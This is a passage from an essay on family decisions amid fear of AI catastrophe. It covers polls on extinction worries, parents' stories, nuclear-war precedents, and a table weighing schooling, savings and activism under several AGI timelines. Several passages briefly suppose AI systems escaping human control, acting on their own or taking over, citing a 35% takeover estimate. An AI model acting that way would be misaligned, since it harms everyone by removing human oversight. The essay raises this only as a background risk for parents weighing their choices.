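The uncertainty may also never end, since a couple who wait until AI looks safe may find that by then something else looks dangerous. The Straits Times' *Why so few babies* describes an American couple who spent five years preparing to start trying for a baby when the wife turned 30, in 2025. They put the plan on hold that year because of wildfires, fear of racial profiling and worries about unvaccinated classmates, saying "it's just impossible to know". AI was not among the reasons they gave. The article reports that researchers increasingly see anxiety about the future as a cause of falling birth rates, even in countries with generous support for parents.

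Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent. In 1948 C. S. Lewis wrote that if an atomic bomb was going to destroy everyone, they should be "doing sensible and human things" when it came, such as bathing the children. Mowshowitz recalls that employees of RAND, who planned nuclear strategy, didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. He thinks a small but real risk of this kind shouldn't radically change how people live unless their work affects the risk. The nuclear danger still hasn't ended, so anyone who decided in 1948 to have children only once it was over would never have had them.

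Wise tells of a couple in the 1980s who asked their priest whether it was all right to have a child when there might be a nuclear war. He said yes, and their child became Wise's friend. Wise calls this fortunate for the friend, but a commenter objects that the example proves little, because if priests had told everyone to wait, there might have been a baby boom in the 1990s, and other people would now be glad their parents had listened.

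The world's survival doesn't prove the priest right either, because a couple can take a reckless risk and be lucky. His advice would have been just as good or bad if there had been a war in 1990. It was good advice if the risk was small, or if a few happy years of life are worth having.

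## What parents believe, and choices for children already born

People who already have children may share the fear of AI that others feel when deciding whether to have them, and some of the choices they still face depend on how AI turns out.

### What the public expects

By early September 2026, 64% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become powerful enough to seriously threaten humanity's survival. Vesti.bg gives this figure in its Bulgarian version of a CNN article, Shammas's *Parents confront a new fear* (2026), but doesn't name the pollster or give the sample size. Polls on similar questions have found between 27% and 73%, and the wording probably explains much of the difference.

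The lowest figure comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 adults for Yahoo how likely it was that "AI will destroy humanity", and 53% said somewhat or very likely, according to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things*.

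Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports the highest figure, with 73% of adults very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% could truthfully be among the 73% but not the 27%.

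The answers shouldn't be taken too literally. In the Yahoo poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. If everyone answered both questions, at least 24% called both likely.

People who expect extinction also don't seem to vote on it. In Jain's poll, 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. About 2% of voters both named AI and thought extinction likely, while 25% thought extinction likely but didn't name AI. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction made AI a top issue, hardly more than the 6% of all voters who did. They may think extinction is far off, or that politicians can't prevent it, or they may not really have meant "likely".

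The fear also predates the news of September 2026. In May 2023, Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* reported that most Americans believed AI could threaten civilisation. Since that year, concern about AI ending humanity has risen from 42% to 61% among liberals but hardly changed among conservatives (45% to 44%), according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. These polls are weak evidence about the risk itself, and Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* rightly warns against treating majority opinion as a proxy for reality here.

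### Fear about money

In October 2025 YouGov and Capita, an organisation that works on family policy, asked American parents of children under 12 how AI would affect their family's long-term economic security. Capita's *Parents Fear AI, But the Risk to Families Is Not Evenly Distributed* (2025) reports that 44% expected it to fall, 19% expected it to rise and 38% expected no meaningful change. Fathers were twice as likely as mothers to expect an improvement (26% against 13%). These answers don't measure whether parents think AI could cause human extinction.

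Still, the two fears tend to go together. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways. The survey can't show whether one fear causes the other. Much of the fear for humanity is about people misusing AI rather than AI taking over. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

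### Parents in the news

Shammas's article describes several people upset by the September warnings. Molly Kinder, a mother of three who runs an organisation on AI and jobs, read them on her way home from taking her children to school, then cleared her morning to write a long series of posts about her fear. Liz Black, a writer near Philadelphia, says the danger is always at the back of her mind, but she tries to focus on her three-and-a-half-year-old son. A therapist from North Carolina went to Washington with Pause AI US, a group that wants to halt advanced AI development. She showed congressional staff a photograph of her 16-year-old daughter and was in tears by the end of every meeting.

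David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, says he has no children partly because of what could happen if people lose control of AI. He has worried about the risk for more than 15 years and runs a nonprofit that warns the public about it. Julie Scelfo, who founded Mothers Against Media Addiction, is more concerned about what technology is already doing to children's education and mental health.

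Interviews like these show what frightened people do and how they explain it, which a poll with four possible answers can't. But they don't show how many such people there are, because reporters writing about frightened parents seek them out, and both Kinder and Krueger work on AI for a living. It's also impossible to tell from an interview whether Krueger would have had children if not for AI, since AI is only part of his reason. Black had hesitated too, over worries that included climate change, but a line her mother had written about life being worth repeating helped her decide to have her son.

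### Whether fear changes births

Krueger's statement is evidence that fear of AI has influenced one person's decision. Birth statistics can't yet show whether the September warnings influenced many more, because a couple who decided that month not to conceive will affect the figures only from about June 2027.

In an Opinium poll that September, almost one in four Britons said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. But using a chatbot less is a much smaller sacrifice than not having a child, and people don't always do what they tell pollsters.

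Climate change has a longer record of surveys. *52% of Young Americans Say Climate Change Makes Them Hesitant* takes its figure from a 2024 study in The Lancet Planetary Health of 15,793 Americans aged 16 to 25. The article calls falling birth rates a rational response to a dangerous world. But being hesitant to have children, as Black was, is not the same as deciding against it, and many of the respondents were teenagers.

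Other figures in the same article suggest that fear matters less than its title implies. In 2024 the Pew Research Center published a survey of 770 adults under 50 who thought they were unlikely ever to have children. Of these, 57% said a major reason was that they didn't want any, and 38% gave the state of the world, apart from the environment, as a major reason. These answers only describe intentions, so to learn how many births fear prevents, researchers would have to follow worried and unworried people of the same age and income for years and count their children.

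Widespread fear of nuclear war and high birth rates can coexist. The American baby boom lasted from 1946 to 1964, a period that included the first hydrogen bombs and the Cuban missile crisis. The fear may still have reduced births, since people were also richer and marrying younger, which could have masked its effect.

### Choices under three dates

A child who is four at the end of 2026 will be eight at the end of 2030 and 28 at the end of 2050. Suppose AGI arrives when she is eight, when she is 28, or not in her lifetime. AGI wouldn't necessarily be a catastrophe, so in either of the first two cases she might die or she might live, perhaps much richer or with parents who have lost their jobs.

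| Choice | AGI in 2030 | AGI in 2050 | No AGI in her lifetime | Good in all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A broad education that she mostly enjoys | Good while it lasts | Also prepares her for her twenties | Also prepares her for a whole career | Yes |
| Years of pressure towards one career | The career may not exist | She may get a few years of it | She may get decades of it | No |
| Moderate savings | Useless if everyone is dead or rich, vital if her parents lose their jobs | Pay for training or a home | Pay for training or a home | Mostly |
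| More time together | Possibly the only years they have | Good in itself | Good in itself | Yes |
| Two weeks' food, water and medicine | Help in a short emergency | Help in a short emergency | Help in a short emergency | Yes |
| Honest answers to her questions | She can bring her worries home | She can bring her worries home | She can bring her worries home | Yes |
| Campaigning for independent safety standards | Urgent, with little time to succeed | Over 20 years to succeed | Could still reduce misuse by people | Yes |
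| Campaigning for a halt to advanced AI | Could save her life | Could save her life, or delay useful medicine | Could delay useful medicine | No |

**Schooling.** Parents already disagree about how much AI a child should use. EWN's *Anxious parents face tough choices on AI* (2025) describes a mother who lets her son use it only under supervision, for things they can't find in a book or an ordinary search, because she wants him to think for himself. Several parents cite a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which people who worked without generative AI showed more brain activity. The study is weak evidence about how a child will think at 20. But while nobody knows which professions will be hiring in 2044, being able to read well, reason and get on with people will be of some use in any future a child lives to see.

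**Savings.** Suppose parents can either spend some money now or invest it for n years at a return of r a year after inflation. Let p be the chance that the money will be useless by then, because everyone is either dead or so rich that it makes no difference. If money is otherwise worth as much to the family later as it is now, saving is better when

(1 − p) × (1 + r)ⁿ > 1

At 4% a year over the 14 years until the girl turns 18, this is true as long as p is below 42%. Parents who are confident that AGI will come by 2030 and leave everyone rich or dead could therefore reasonably save less. But 44% of the parents in Capita's survey expected AI to make their own family less secure, a possibility the formula leaves out. In that case, savings would be worth more to them than they are today.

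**Time together.** Spending more time with a child is the easiest choice, because she will probably leave home at around 18 whatever AI does. Giving up a job to be with her because of a forecast of AGI in 2030 would be riskier. If AGI came in 2050 or never, the family would go without that income for decades.

**Emergency supplies.** Stored food and water would be as useful in a power cut caused by an AI agent as in one caused by a storm. They would not help the child if AI killed everyone, and would help little if machines took over the farmland. A bunker would cost far more and would be worth having only in a disaster bad enough to kill people outside but short enough to wait out.

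**What to tell her.** A four-year-old may never ask, but older children see the news. Bernard and McNall (2026), in *Let's have open and intelligent conversations with our children about AI*, advise adults to ask first, "What have you heard, and what part is bothering you?" The real worry is often smaller than the headline. They also suggest helping the child name the feeling, and warn that a child who hears only "don't worry about it" will take the next worry elsewhere. McNall has an interest in recommending the naming technique because her company supplies schools with programmes that teach it, but asking first is free.

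Adults can also tell children too much. In The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?*, the writer remembers teachers who described radiation sickness in lurid detail and explained that Soviet missiles could hit the principal's car. He thought it would be a miracle if he reached his tenth birthday. Julia Wise writes in *Raising children on the eve of AI* that her family tells its children "not a lot". One of them used to check the window for asteroids after learning about the dinosaurs. A truthful answer for a ten-year-old might be that some experts are very worried and others aren't, that many adults are working on the problem, and that it isn't her job to solve it.

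**Political action.** This is the only choice in the table that could make a catastrophe less likely. One parent's influence is tiny, but the public is already sympathetic. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% thought it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. A complete halt is more divisive, and very few people in the CBS survey wanted to stop AI altogether. Politicians seldom meet voters who, like the therapist from North Carolina, put the issue first.

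### How much to change

One argument for leaving most plans alone is that the risk may be lower than the forecasts suggest. People have expected the end of the world many times, and detailed predictions about the distant future usually miss something. If Toby Ord's estimate of 10% for this century were five times too high, the risk would be 2%. An American's lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1%, and parents respond with seat belts, without rearranging their lives. New dangers also frighten people more than familiar ones. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, tells Broad and Metz in *AI could possibly end humanity* that this is why people wrongly think flying is more dangerous than driving.

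The main objection is that this argument shows only that a small risk should change little. It doesn't apply to a parent who has considered the forecasts and still believes the risk is 10%, or the 35% that Shlegeris gives for a takeover within ten years. Dividing by five is also arbitrary, since a forecast that misses something can as easily be too low as too high.

jefftk makes a better argument for changing little, which is that private preparations matter most if AI doesn't change everything. Even so, a parent who puts the risk at 35% might reasonably save less, take a long-planned family trip next summer instead of in ten years, and spend some evenings on politics.
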